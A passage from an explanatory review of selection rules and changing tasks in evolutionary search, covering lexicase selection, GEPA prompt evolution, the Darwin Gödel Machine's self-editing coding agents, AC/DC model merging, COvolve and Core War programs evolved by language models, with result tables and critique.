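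When errors are real numbers, programs rarely tie exactly, so the first case would decide almost every selection. A variant called ε-lexicase therefore keeps every program whose error is within a tolerance ε of the best. In the table, a tolerance of 3 would make W the parent every time, because W is always within 3 of the best and each of the others eventually drops out. The tolerance shifts selection from specialists towards all-rounders, and *Automating Parent Selection Configuration in Genetic Programming with Agentic AI* (2026) notes that it can change performance substantially.

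### Removing the specialists

Lexicase has beaten tournament selection on two standard collections of programming problems, according to *Lexicase Selection Parameter Analysis* (2024). Helmuth and colleagues found a hint of why in one earlier run, whose final generation contained 45 different correct programs, all children of one parent. That parent and its own parent both had total errors in the worst quarter of their generations.

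To test whether such programs matter, they evolved solutions to eight beginner programming exercises, with 1,000 programs per generation. Before choosing parents, they removed the programs with the worst total error, keeping between 10% and 100% of the population. With lexicase, success fell significantly on all eight problems as they kept fewer programs. With tournament selection, the filter made no significant difference on any of them. Even without the filter, tournaments took only 3.3% of their parents from the worse half of the population, compared with 7.9% for lexicase.

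They also measured diversity, as the share of programs with distinct outputs on the test cases. It was very low under tournament selection on every problem. It was higher under lexicase, and the filter reduced it on seven of the eight problems. On the eighth, averaging a list of numbers, the filter raised diversity but success still fell. Diversity alone therefore can't explain lexicase's success.

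### Changing the sample of cases every generation

Running every program on every case takes a lot of computation, so researchers often use a small random sample of cases and draw a new one each generation. This turns a fixed set of tasks into a changing one, much like domain randomisation.

*Informed Down-Sampled Lexicase Selection* (2023) points out that a random sample can leave out an important case for several generations and overuse cases that test the same thing. Informed sampling tries to avoid this by periodically running a few programs on all the cases and recording which programs solve each one. It treats two cases as redundant if the same programs solve both. The algorithm picks one case at random, then repeatedly adds the case that differs most from those already in the sample. Enhanced POET's novelty measure similarly compares courses by how the agents rank on them.

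Boldi, Bao and colleagues (2023), in *Untangling the Effects of Down-Sampling and Selection in Genetic Programming*, compared four selection rules on six programming problems. They ran each combination 50 times per problem, with the same limit of 60 million program executions. Each program ran either on all 200 cases or on a sample of 10, which left enough computation for many more generations. The table adds up the successful runs, out of 300:

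| Selection rule | All cases | Random sample | Informed sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportionate | 0 | 25 | 19 |
| Tournament | 16 | 118 | 129 |
| Tournament with resource sharing | 16 | 83 | 149 |
| Lexicase | 71 | 154 | 201 |

Lexicase had the most successes in every column. But tournament selection with a random sample beat lexicase with all the cases, so sampling sometimes helped more than a better selection rule did. Informed sampling was significantly better than random sampling only with lexicase and resource sharing, the two rules that protect rare abilities. On one problem, lexicase succeeded 11 times with all the cases, 10 times with random samples and 49 times with informed samples.

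Boldi and colleagues suspect that the extra generations help a varied population but do little for one that has already converged, though they did not measure diversity in these runs. They chose most of the problems because earlier work had shown how informed sampling affected them, so the totals do not represent programming problems in general.

Sampling could help because the tasks change or because each generation takes less computation. Boldi, Helmuth and Spector (2022), in *The Environmental Discontinuity Hypothesis for Down-Sampled Lexicase Selection*, tried to separate the effects by changing the sample at different speeds. On one problem, lexicase succeeded in 17 of 50 runs with all 200 cases and in 40 with a new random sample of 20 each generation. Replacing only one case per generation gave 35 or 36 successes, depending on which case dropped out. Samples that shared no cases with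 recent ones gave 33. None of these alternatives differed significantly from random sampling, and results on a second problem were similar.

They also cite a 2021 experiment by Helmuth and Spector in which lexicase kept all the cases available but stopped each parent selection after a tenth of them. Sampling did no better, which suggests that it helps by allowing more programs to be tested rather than by changing the tasks.

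*An Exploration of Exploration* (2021) describes earlier work in which lexicase selection with randomly sampled cases lost no diversity but was worse at maintaining specialists. If a whole category of cases is missing for one generation, the programs that specialise in it may disappear before the cases return.

### Two routes to a varied population

*Was Tournament Selection All We Ever Needed?* (Geiger, Briesch and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to comparing how changing tasks and changing the selection rule affect diversity. The researchers evolved formulas to fit seven datasets, with 500 formulas per generation for 2,000 generations and 30 runs per setting. They tested tournament selection and ε-lexicase, each with all the training cases, a random tenth of them, or an informed tenth. They measured diversity as the percentage of formulas with distinct lists of errors.

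When selection used all the cases, ε-lexicase kept the most variety and tournament selection the least. Sampling the cases raised variety under tournament selection nearly to the level of ε-lexicase with all the cases, probably because different cases decide the winners in each generation, so no single formula stays ahead for long. But sampling lowered variety under ε-lexicase.

So either a changing sample or a different selection rule could keep this population varied, but using both kept it less varied than the selection rule alone. Fixed tasks may therefore produce some of the diversity that researchers credit to changing tasks, if selection doesn't average the scores.

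With sampling, the two rules also found formulas of similar accuracy, and tournament selection took about 40% less time. Geiger and colleagues limit this conclusion to fitting formulas, and in Boldi and colleagues' programming experiments lexicase still did better, even with sampling. The diversity measure is also loose, because it counts two formulas as different even if their errors differ only slightly. And the cases were points from one dataset, which are much more alike than a flat course and one full of gaps.

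### Prompts that are best at something

Similar selection rules now appear in systems that evolve language-model agents. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, evolve prompts, the written instructions that tell a language model how to do a task, and leave the model's weights unchanged. A system may have several parts, each with its own prompt, and a candidate is one complete set of prompts. GEPA splits the training examples into a feedback set and a selection set, scores the initial candidate on the selection set, and repeats these steps:

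1. For each example in the selection set, find the candidates with the best score so far.
2. Set aside any of these that another candidate dominates, and draw a parent from the rest. A candidate's chance is proportional to the number of examples on which it has the best score, including ties.
3. Run the parent on a few examples from the feedback set. Record its reasoning, its scores and any comments from the scoring program, such as error messages.
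4. Have a language model read this record and rewrite one of the parent's prompts.
5. Run the new candidate on the same few examples. If its average improves on the parent's, score it on the whole selection set and add it to the pool.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the candidate with the highest average score on the selection set, so specialists serve only as stepping stones. *AdaGEPA* (2026) explains that the candidates set aside in step 2 stay in the pool but cannot become parents while another candidate dominates them.

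If W, X, Y and Z were prompts, X and Y would each have the best result on two cases and Z on one. Their chances of selection would be 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5, close to those under lexicase, and W would again have no chance. Each example works like a category in the Innovation Engine, where one image could hold several slots.

Agrawal and colleagues tested the selection rule with Qwen3 8B, a small open model, on four benchmarks. These covered answering questions from several documents, following instructions, checking claims and protecting private information. They changed only the way GEPA chose the parent:

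| Choice of parent | Average score | Gain over the initial prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Always the best average | 54.89 | 6.05 |
| From the four best averages | 53.95 | 5.11 |
| Best on at least one example | 61.28 | 12.44 |

On the instruction-following benchmark, always choosing the candidate with the best average lowered the system's score from 36.90 to 30.44. One search using this rule found a single improvement and used the rest of its budget trying to refine it. GEPA's own rule avoided this premature convergence with the same budget.

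The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain comes from looking at individual examples, because GEPA's rule also draws parents at random, while the greedy rule always takes the same parent until another candidate beats it. The effects of these two features are hard to separate when each example is simply right or wrong. Every candidate that answers an example correctly then ties for the best score on it, so a candidate's chance of selection rises in proportion to its total of correct answers. Only the removal of dominated candidates still depends on which examples each one solved. Drawing parents at random in proportion to their average scores would have been a useful further comparison.

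Agrawal and colleagues did not measure how different the prompts were either. They did try to combine specialists by merging candidates from separate lineages in which different parts had improved. With GPT-4.1 Mini, merging increased the average gain across six benchmarks from 12.19 to 13.33 points, but with Qwen3 8B it reduced the gain from 9.62 to 7.17. They suggest that merging helps only once the lineages have become different enough, and that their fixed settings triggered it at the wrong time for the smaller model.

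*Beneath the Surface* (2026), a later analysis of GEPA on coding agents, concludes that GEPA's selection rule can keep task specialists available. AC/DC, which evolves whole language models, also selects on a list of separate skills.

### An archive of coding agents

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, kept the tasks fixed but preserved old agents in another way. Each agent is a program that uses a language model to write and edit code, and it can edit its own program too. The language model itself doesn't change. Starting from one simple agent, the system repeats these steps:

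1. Choose a parent from the archive of earlier agents.
2. Have a separate language model read the parent's record on the benchmark and propose one improvement.
3. Let the parent add the improvement to its own code, which creates a new agent.
4. Test the new agent on a few benchmark tasks, and on more if it does well.
5. Add it to the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

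Unlike GEPA, the system scores each agent by the share of tasks it solves, without regard to which ones. The weight of an agent with score α and *n* working children is:

weight = 1 / (1 + exp(−10 × (α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

An agent that solves 50% of the tasks and has four working children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. An agent that solves 30% and has no children gets about 0.12, so it is slightly more likely to become a parent. The formula gives more weight to good agents that the search has not yet explored much.

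Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 iterations on SWE-bench, a set of real bugs and requests from software projects, and on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. They compared it with a version that always modified the most recent working agent, one that always modified the best agent, and one in which the initial agent made all the modifications. The language models they used date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores are mainly useful for comparing the versions.

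| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| No archive, always the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Always the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Initial agent makes all changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |

Without an archive, a bad modification became the starting point for all later ones, and the agents hardly improved. The greedy version achieved about three fifths of the full system's advantage over the version without an archive on SWE-bench, and two thirds on Polyglot, so most of the benefit came from being able to return to the best agent. The full system's lead over the greedy version, 10.3 points on SWE-bench and 8 on Polyglot, is better evidence for keeping weaker agents as parents. The ancestry of the best SWE-bench agent also supports keeping them, since two agents in that line scored below their parents and a greedy search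 would probably have abandoned it.

The full system averaged 40.7% over three runs on Polyglot, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so that result looks stable. A run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000 with the full system and about $10,000 without the archive, so part of the gap in scores may reflect extra testing. Zhang and colleagues measured the agents' scores but not how much the agents differed. They suggest that a later system could evolve the benchmark tasks along with the agents.

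Another problem is how to recognise a promising weak agent in the archive. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, guides its search by measuring how productive a clade is, meaning an agent and its descendants.

### Comparisons with task schedules

Two experiments with simulated robots compared lexicase selection with the kinds of task schedule that researchers have used to prevent premature convergence, although both measured performance, not diversity. In 2017, Moore and Stanton, in *Lexicase Selection Outperforms Previous Strategies for Incremental Evolution of Virtual Creature Controllers*, evolved four-legged robots to climb over a wall that could have any of 100 heights. Some populations faced only the highest wall, some a random height each generation, and some a wall that repeatedly grew and shrank. Lexicase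 populations faced five random heights each generation, and each height counted as a separate case.

With equal numbers of simulations, lexicase beat the random schedule and the single highest wall but did not differ significantly from the growing and shrinking walls. After tuning, lexicase did better than all of them, although some tuned versions used more simulations. Lexicase's five wall heights changed every generation, so the experiment compared two ways of using changing tasks and did not test lexicase on a fixed set.

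In *Lexicase Selection for Multi-task Evolutionary Robotics*, Stanton and Moore later used lexicase in every run and varied when the robots faced each task. The robots had to cross walls and also either turn towards a target or carry a load without dropping it. Some populations faced both tasks in every generation, and others faced one at a time, switching every generation or every 50. For walls and turning, which reward similar movement, the schedule made no difference. Crossing walls rewards fast movement and carrying rewards steady movement, and for this pair, facing both tasks in every generation worked significantly better than switching. This fits the three-agent example, where selecting on one task at a time loses the specialists in the other.

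No study appears to have compared the diversity of agents evolved with lexicase on a fixed set of tasks with that of agents from a system like POET. The result probably depends on the tasks in the fixed set. If they are all as hard as the courses in POET's direct-training tests, most walkers will freeze at the first obstacle, and lexicase will mostly preserve differences among walkers that are stuck. If the set includes easy and intermediate courses, someone has to choose them in advance, which POET was meant to automate. A fair test could take the courses from a finished POET run, evolve one population on all of them with lexicase, and give both methods the same amount of simulation. It would need to compare the agents' gaits and the courses each agent can cross, as well as the best scores.

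## Language models as task writers and as the evolved population, 2023 to 2026

POET admits a new course if an agent can nearly solve it, and it favours courses that differ from earlier ones. A course can meet both criteria and still not be worth learning. For example, an agent that can cross a gap of 4.0 units can learn to cross one of 4.2, but the practice adds almost nothing. The problem grows with the space of possible tasks, because most of the tasks an agent could learn next are small variations on ones it has mastered. Enhanced POET's novelty measure, PATA-EC, filters out some of these by favouring courses that rank the agents differently, but such courses aren't necessarily worth learning.

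### Asking a language model what is worth learning

In OMNI (2023), Zhang, Lehman and colleagues used a language model to judge which tasks are interesting. People write a lot about what interests and bores them, so a model trained on that writing should be usable for judging both. OMNI estimates how quickly the agent's success rate on each task is changing. It also gives the language model a list of tasks the agent already does well and asks which of the others would be interesting next. Training then favours interesting tasks on which the agent's success rate is changing quickly.

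The researchers tested this in Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game, where they padded a small set of worthwhile tasks with repetitive variants and practically impossible tasks. An agent trained on random tasks wasted much of its time on the impossible ones. Choosing tasks by learning progress alone avoided those, but the repetitive tasks were easy to learn and distracted the agent. Adding the language model's judgement worked best. Since the researchers had decided which tasks were padding, the experiment mainly shows that the model's judgement matched theirs.

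OMNI chose from tasks that people had described in advance. OMNI-EPIC (2024), by Faldor and colleagues, has language models write each environment as code, including the reward and the test for success. The system looks up similar tasks in an archive of solved and failed ones, proposes a new task in words, and writes a program for it in a physics simulator. A model then compares the new task with the most similar ones in the archive and rejects it if it adds nothing interesting. If the task is accepted, a simulated robot trains on it by reinforcement learning.

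Faldor and colleagues tested two versions of the system, one without the archive and one without the step that judges whether tasks are interesting. Both produced less varied tasks, covering less of a map of task descriptions. Both also scored lower on ANNECS, the count of new courses that agents solve, when only interesting tasks were counted. This second result is partly circular, because one version lacked the step that selects interesting tasks. Neither measure shows how varied the agents were.

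### How varied are model-written tasks?

A language model that writes tasks may repeat itself, as the models did when Gurkan and colleagues asked them to rewrite a program 300 times. Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *The World Won't Stay Still*, measured this repetition in a simulated online shop, where an AI agent uses tools to serve customers. Their system, ProEvolve, represents the shop as a graph of its data and tools. A language model plans each change as an edit to the graph, such as adding the data and tools for payment by instalments, then writes the matching code.

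For comparison, they gave the same coding agent the same shop and a matched computing budget, but no graph and only a loose description of the change, such as "add a capability". Each method produced 50 separate extensions of the original shop.

| Measure | Graph edits first | Simply asked for a change |
|---|---|---|
| New tools per extension | 10.8 | 21.0 |
| Share of tools that are distinct | 0.645 | 0.394 |
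| Average distance between two extensions' tools | 0.976 | 0.867 |

The distance between two extensions is 1 minus the fraction of their distinct tools that they share. If one extension adds refunds and gift cards and another adds refunds and reviews, they share one tool out of three, so the distance is 0.67. The model without a graph therefore wrote about twice as many tools but kept writing the same ones.

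The gap in the table overstates the difference in variety, because the share of distinct tools tends to fall as more tools are written, and the unguided model wrote more. If the share means distinct tools divided by all new tools, the unguided model wrote about 410 distinct tools and ProEvolve about 350. The unguided model repeated itself more often, but its tools were not necessarily less varied overall. Comparing equal numbers of tools would have shown which set was more varied. The agents that used the shops did not evolve, so the experiment concerns only the tasks.

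*Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (Zong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems in which tasks and language-model agents change together. It describes task writers that adjust difficulty to the agent's success rate and others that turn failed attempts into new tasks. Its definition of coevolution requires two parts of a system to change and to put pressure on each other, but does not require several different agents to survive.

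### Merging language models

*Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (Dai, Meinardus and colleagues, 2026) describes AC/DC (Assessment Coevolving with Diverse Capabilities), a system from the company Sakana AI that keeps a population of language models. It starts from three versions of one model, usually a general assistant, a version trained further on mathematics and one trained further on code.

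A child model is a weighted average of what its parents learned after they diverged from the shared base model:

child = base + w × (parent 1 − base) + (1 − w) × (parent 2 − base)

Suppose one connection has a weight of 1.0 in the base model, 1.4 in the mathematics model and 0.8 in the code model. With *w* = 0.75, the child's weight is 1.0 + 0.75 × 0.4 − 0.25 × 0.2 = 1.25. The system draws the mixing proportions at random for every child. Mutation then breaks each table of weights into independent patterns and slightly changes the strength of the 256 strongest. Averaging alone mostly recombines the parents. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the starting models limit what the system can find.

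A run lasts 50 generations, with 16 active models and 250 active tasks. Each task consists of a question and a short program that scores the answer. In every generation, AC/DC does the following:

1. It makes eight children from the active models.
2. It runs each child on the active tasks and records a list of passes and failures, the child's skill vector.
3. A judge model reads the child's answers to three random tasks, and the system discards the child if they are gibberish.
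4. From the parents and the remaining children, it selects the next 16 models.

Every fifth generation, the tasks change too. A larger model, Qwen2.5 72B, takes an existing task and writes a harder, easier or quite different one, depending on how many of the current models pass the existing task. A judge model compares the new task with the three most similar tasks in the full archive and rejects it if it adds too little. The task writer then tries to solve its own task, runs the scoring program, and corrects mistakes in up to three rounds. If no model in the population can solve the new task, the old one replaces it.

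The conditions on both sides resemble those in POET and minimal criterion coevolution, but AC/DC has no niches. Every model is evaluated on every active task, so a model can't be protected by having its own task, and any protection has to come from the selection rule.

### A rule that rewards filling gaps

The rule, Dominated Novelty Search, compares each model only with models that solve more tasks. For model *i* and a better model *j*, it calculates:

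gap(i, j) = 100 × (weight of the tasks that *i* solves and *j* does not) / (weight of all tasks)

A task's weight is the share of the population that fails it, so rare abilities count for more. Model *i*'s score is the average of its three smallest gaps, or of all its gaps if it has fewer than three. The best model always stays in the population.

In an example with ten equally weighted tasks, model P solves tasks 1 to 8, Q solves 1 to 7, and R solves 1, 2, 9 and 10. P solves every task that Q solves, so Q's score is 0. R solves two tasks that both P and Q fail, so its score is 20. If there is room for two models, P and R stay, although Q solves seven tasks and R only four. Resource sharing and lexicase selection favour unusual abilities in a similar way. Unlike lexicase, this rule can also keep a specialist when another model solves everything the specialist solves. If a model that solves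 all ten tasks joined the three, R's gaps to the new model, P and Q would be 0, 20 and 20, so R would score about 13. P and Q would score 0. With three such models added, R would score 0 too.

The final step chooses a group of three or eight models from those saved during the run. It looks for the group that together solves the most model-written tasks in the archive, without using the benchmarks on which Dai and colleagues later test the group.

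### Coverage, and what it counts

Their main measure is coverage, the share of questions that at least one model in the group answers correctly:

coverage = (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_Q) / Q

Here *Q* is the number of questions, and c is 1 for a question that at least one model answers correctly and 0 otherwise. If there are ten questions, and one model answers questions 1 to 6 correctly and another answers 4 to 8 correctly, the coverage is 80%.

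Both real differences in skill and luck raise this measure. A model that answers a question correctly half the time will get it right at least once in eight independent tries with probability 1 − 0.5⁸, or 99.6%. On a multiple-choice question, four guesses can cover all four options. Dai and colleagues therefore removed the options from their multiple-choice benchmarks and had a model judge the written answers. They also compared AC/DC with a general model that answered three or eight times with some randomness, which is the most important comparison because it gives one model the same number of attempts.

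The table shows how far AC/DC's groups were ahead or behind, in percentage points averaged over eight benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. The "experts" are the three starting models, each answering once. In the last two columns, a judge model or a scoring model chose one final answer from the group's attempts.

| Model family | Coverage, 3 models v experts | Coverage, 3 models v one model sampled 3 times | Coverage, 8 models v one model sampled 8 times | Single answer, 3 v 3 samples | Single answer, 8 v 8 samples |
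|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | +2.06 | −0.45 | −1.04 | +2.33 | +0.34 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +4.40 | +0.40 | +0.61 | +0.27 | −0.83 |
| Qwen3 14B | −0.21 | +0.49 | +1.54 | +0.29 | +0.50 |
| DeepSeek V1 7B | +9.69 | +9.35 | +7.04 | +4.49 | +7.92 |
| Llama 3 8B | −1.25 | −2.61 | −4.09 | −2.44 | −2.68 |

Dai and colleagues report an average coverage gain of 3.99 points over the experts. The average gain over repeated sampling is 2.45 points for groups of three and 2.04 points for groups of eight. These averages leave out the Llama 3 family, which they discuss separately. Its starting models merge badly, and many of their children wrote gibberish. Including Llama 3 reduces the gains over repeated sampling to about 1.4 and 0.8 points.

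Most of the remaining gain over repeated sampling comes from DeepSeek. The three Qwen families alone average 0.15 points above repeated sampling with three models and 0.37 with eight. DeepSeek's general model was weak at mathematics. Sampled eight times, it covered 35% of a set of hard mathematics problems, while the evolved group covered 64%. In the Qwen2 and Qwen3 families, the general model was already about as good as the evolved group on those problems. The method therefore seems to help most when the starting models have different strengths that one merged model can combine.

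The hand-picked experts also do better with more attempts. When Dai and colleagues spread eight calls over the three experts, they had higher coverage than eight evolved models in all three Qwen families, by 2.71, 0.44 and 0.77 points, but AC/DC led by 6.74 points with DeepSeek. The Qwen3 result depends on the experts' score of 95.4% on one coding benchmark. That score is almost nine points above any other coverage score there and may be a misprint. Dai and colleagues object that the division of calls was hand-tuned, but a user who has the three starting models can choose one in minutes, while a run of AC/DC takes about 324 GPU hours.

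The Qwen2.5 results are also less reliable than they look. They match, to two decimal places, the results of a run that Dai and colleagues started without a coding task to test how much the starting tasks matter. Two other runs used all four starting tasks, and on the four benchmarks with written answers they averaged lower coverage than repeated sampling, with both three and eight models.

Coverage also makes the groups look stronger than a single large model, because the large model answered only once. Eight Qwen2.5 models of 7 billion parameters covered 9.78 points more than the 72-billion-parameter version. The small general model also beat the large one, by 68.7% to 65.3%, when sampled only three times.

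The evolved groups lose much of their advantage when they must give one final answer, which is what a user normally wants. With a judge choosing that answer, the three hand-picked experts did better than three evolved models in four of the five families. DeepSeek was again the exception, with AC/DC ahead by 11.73 points. Choosing well among conflicting answers is a separate problem from producing them, so a varied group can include the right answer and still be of little use.

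### Did changing the tasks matter?

Dai and colleagues estimated how AC/DC would perform on a fixed set of tasks instead of running it that way for 50 generations. The tasks first change after generation 5, so they took the models an existing Qwen2.5 run had produced by then and assumed that further evolution on the same tasks would not improve them. Coverage was 60.16% for three of these models and 64.31% for eight, compared with 60.27% and 67.93% after full runs with changing tasks.

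The gain of 3.62 points for eight models could come from the changing tasks, but the full runs also had 45 more generations of merging and more models to choose from. Dai and colleagues support their assumption by showing that fewer and fewer new models entered the population on a fixed set of benchmark problems, while AC/DC kept admitting them. But new models don't necessarily have new abilities, because every change of tasks also changes the scores, which can let in models that are merely different.

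A separate experiment, which comes closer to holding the tasks fixed, applied the same selection rule to 200 problems from four existing benchmarks, using the Qwen2 family. On seven test benchmarks, the fixed tasks led to 60.18% coverage with three models and 66.48% with eight. AC/DC reached 60.82% and 69.00%, even though two of the four benchmarks used for selection were also among the tests. When another test benchmark was added, the fixed tasks did slightly better than AC/DC with three models but still worse with eight.

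This is the study's best evidence that evolving the tasks helped, and the benefit appears mainly in the larger group, where variety matters more. But AC/DC's tasks also covered far more subjects, from legal arguments to regular expressions, which may explain some of the benefit. The researchers could have separated the two effects by adding a comparison run on a fixed random sample of the roughly 1,000 tasks that a finished run had written.

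They also removed parts of the system, again with Qwen2:

| Version | Coverage, 3 models | Coverage, 8 models |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 60.82% | 69.00% |
| Select only by number of tasks solved | 58.36% | 67.82% |
| No mutation | 59.66% | 67.81% |
| No novelty check on tasks | 60.32% | 68.63% |
| No gibberish check on models | 58.43% | 68.12% |
| None of the four | 58.46% | 61.98% |

Rejecting tasks that resembled earlier ones made the least difference. Selecting for complementary skills made a larger difference, which fits the idea that the selection rule preserves variety when there are no niches. For eight models, removing all four parts together lowered performance by 7 points, about twice the total loss from removing each part separately, so the parts seem to compensate for one another.

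The tasks became more varied during a run, though more slowly in later generations. Three reviewers compared 47 model-written tasks with 49 from standard benchmarks. They judged 69% of the model-written tasks to be unlike existing benchmarks and 38% to be creative, compared with 10% and 6% of the benchmark tasks. They rated 98% of the model-written tasks as correct, but some contain errors. In one published example, the task is to write a program that finds the longest sequence of letters appearing in the same order in two lists. In one of the task's two versions, the expected answer for ABCDE and EDCBA is ABCDE, but the real answer has only one letter, so a correct program fails.

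There is less evidence about the variety of the models. On a knowledge benchmark, the eight evolved models had different strengths, and one answered chemistry questions that none of the others could. The comparison group showed almost no such differences, but it consisted of one model sampled eight times. The three starting models would have been a better comparison, since they differ by design. Dai and colleagues did not track how much the models differed from one another in each generation, or compare this with a population on fixed tasks.

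They did find stepping stones. One member of a final group descends from a model that passed 47.6% of its tasks, fewer than either of its parents (52.8% and 48.8%). Selecting models by the number of tasks solved might well have removed that ancestor.

### A mixture of past programs

In COvolve, the agents are programs. Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *COvolve*, had one language model, GPT-5.2, write both the environments and the policies, which are the programs that choose the agent's actions. The environment writer tries to lower the policies' success rate and the policy writer tries to raise it. Each round has four steps:

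1. The model writes several modified versions of a policy, and the one that does best on the newest environment joins the collection.
2. The system tests every policy on every environment so far, which gives a table of success rates.
3. It calculates the mixture of policies with the highest success rate on its worst environment.
4. The model writes several modified environments, and the one on which this mixture does worst joins the collection.

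The mixture assigns each policy a probability, and the agent draws one policy at the start of each attempt. The mixture is a Nash equilibrium of the game between policies and environments. In the three-agent example, C scores 7 on both tasks. Drawing A or B with equal probability averages (10 + 2) / 2 = 6 on each, so the equilibrium is C alone. If C scored 5 on both, the even mixture of A and B would be better, and both specialists would stay in use. The draw doesn't depend on the task, so this mixture would average 6 where a specialist in its own POET niche would score 10.

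COvolve protects against forgetting by keeping every policy, so any of them can regain weight later. If the newest program fails on an old environment, the equilibrium gives weight to an earlier program that can solve it. Searching for environments that defeat the mixture would by itself favour impossible ones, the problem that led Dennis and colleagues to use regret. COvolve therefore relies on hand-written checks that each environment has a solution.

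The researchers used three domains: mazes with keys and locked doors, movement around obstacles on a flat plane, and city driving in the simulator CARLA. They compared the equilibrium mixture with the newest policy alone and with an even mixture of all policies so far. In the main run, the newest policy did worse on older environments as the collection grew, while the equilibrium mixture maintained its success rate. These results come from one run per domain, with a second in the appendix.

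They then tested the programs on standard environments that had played no part in the runs. The figures are average success rates from two runs, with 100 attempts each:

| Test | Newest policy | Even mixture | Equilibrium mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with six rooms | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Maze with a key and a door | 1.00 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Maze with a locked room | 1.00 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Driving in a new town | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.71 |

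The newest policy tied with the equilibrium mixture in all three mazes, which were much easier than the ones the system had generated. The two differed only in driving, where a gap of 0.09 is weak evidence because each method had only two runs. The even mixture did worst everywhere, so keeping old agents is harmful if a system uses them regardless of how good they are.

We can see why in the mazes, where the newest policy in the main run was also the best single policy on all the mazes so far. It searches for the shortest plan through the maze, taking keys and doors into account, and plans again after every step. Once a program this general exists, the equilibrium gains little from including the others. Driving has no such complete solution, and the older programs were still useful.

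Sygkounas and colleagues also asked the model to write a policy directly for the hardest environment in each domain, and it failed every time. These environments came from the system's own run, as did the targets in POET's comparison with direct training. Two standard reinforcement learning methods succeeded in 12% and 69% of attempts in the first maze but never in the later ones.

The researchers compare success rates but do not measure how much the programs differ. A simple measure would be the number of policies with a noticeable probability in the equilibrium, which shows how many distinct specialists the current environments require. If that number stayed at one, the changing tasks would have produced a single all-rounder, however many old programs the system had stored.

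## Changing opponents and convergence between runs, 2025 and 2026

The changing tasks in COvolve are environments, but tasks can also be opponents, which become stronger as the search produces better ones. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to evolve programs for Core War, a 1984 programming game in which programs try to crash each other. Over successive rounds, the programs could beat a wider range of opponents, and separate runs became more alike.

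The game places the competing programs at random positions in a circular memory of 8,000 cells, with one instruction per cell, and runs one instruction from each program in turn. The memory doesn't separate code from data, so a program can overwrite its opponent with an instruction that stops any process that reaches it. Some programs scatter such instructions through the memory, some copy themselves to many places, and others search for the opponent before attacking. A program can also split into many processes, and an opponent has to stop all of them to win.

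### One new program per round

A run starts with a single program, w₀. In round *t*, the algorithm searches for the program that does best against all earlier winners at once, averaged over random starting positions:

wₜ = the program w with the highest average fitness(w; w₀, w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

The new winner joins the list of opponents, and the older winners never change. In a battle of *N* programs over *T* steps, the programs still running at each step share *N*/*T* points equally. A program that survives for *s* steps therefore has

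fitness = (N / T) × (1/a₁ + 1/a₂ + … + 1/aₛ)

where aᵢ is the number of programs still running at step *i*. If a program crashes its only opponent a quarter of the way through a battle, it earns 0.25 points for the first quarter and 1.5 for the rest. Its opponent gets 0.25. The rule rewards both surviving and eliminating others.

Within a round, the search uses MAP-Elites with a grid based on the number of threads a program starts and the number of memory cells it uses. A small language model, GPT-4.1 mini, makes the mutations, and the search scores each new version over 20 battles. The fittest program in the grid wins the round, and the next round starts a new grid from only the earlier winners.

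### Specialists from single rounds

Kumar and colleagues first ran single rounds, with a separate search of 1,000 iterations against each of 294 programs written by people. Programs the language model wrote without any search beat 1.7% of the human programs on average. Together, the evolved programs beat 89.1% of the human programs and beat or tied 283 of the 294 (96.3%), but a single evolved program beat or tied only 27.9% on average.

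These searches resemble POET niches without transfer, since each had its own fixed task and most produced a specialist. The collective figure is high partly because every human program faced one program evolved to beat it and 293 others that might beat it by luck.

### What became more alike

The researchers then ran the full algorithm 96 times, each time starting from a different human program. They tested the winner of every round, one on one, against 317 human programs that had not been its opponents in the search. The winners beat or tied a larger share of these programs as the rounds went on. One evolved program, which the researchers chose as an example of a strong one, beat or tied 84.5% of them.

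They compared the winners from different runs by behaviour, meaning each winner's list of 317 fitness scores, and by code. They represented the code as a text embedding, a list of numbers that a language model calculates so that similar texts get similar lists. Over the rounds, the winners' behaviour varied less and less between runs, while their code varied about as much as before. Within each run, behaviour also changed less and less from one round to the next. Kumar and colleagues compare the growing similarity between runs to convergent evolution, in which mammals and insects evolved eyes independently.

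The convergence was weak. It was visible only in statistics across all 96 runs and did not appear in every run. The trend follows a logarithmic curve, so complete convergence would take an exponential number of rounds.

The measure of behaviour also makes some convergence automatic. Two programs that each beat 30% of the opponents may have beaten entirely different ones, but two that each beat 80% must both have beaten at least 60% of the opponents. The lists of scores therefore tend to become more alike as the programs improve, even if the programs fight in different ways. Recordings of battles between evolved programs show varied strategies. The grids already record threads and memory use, so comparing these between the winners of different runs would have shown whether their ways of fighting converged too.

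To test whether MAP-Elites mattered, the researchers put all programs in a single cell, so only the fittest survived. The search then found weaker programs, especially in later rounds. Variety within a round therefore helped the search, probably by keeping stepping stones that a greedy search would have discarded. The comparison covers only fitness, so it doesn't show how removing MAP-Elites would affect convergence between runs.

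### Why the opponents favour an all-rounder

Round *t* has *t* opponents, only one of them new, so the newest winner makes up half of the opposition in round 2 but a twentieth in round 20. The objective therefore changes less with each round, and a program that won one round already comes close to meeting the next round's objective. This explains much of the slowdown within each run.

Each program also faces all its opponents in one battle and gets a single score, so it can't survive by specializing against one of them. In the three-agent example, this is like scoring A, B and C on both tasks together, which keeps only C. The round robin of obstacle courses had a similar effect on Stensby and colleagues' robots. In POET, each course keeps its own agent, which another agent can replace only by doing better on that course.

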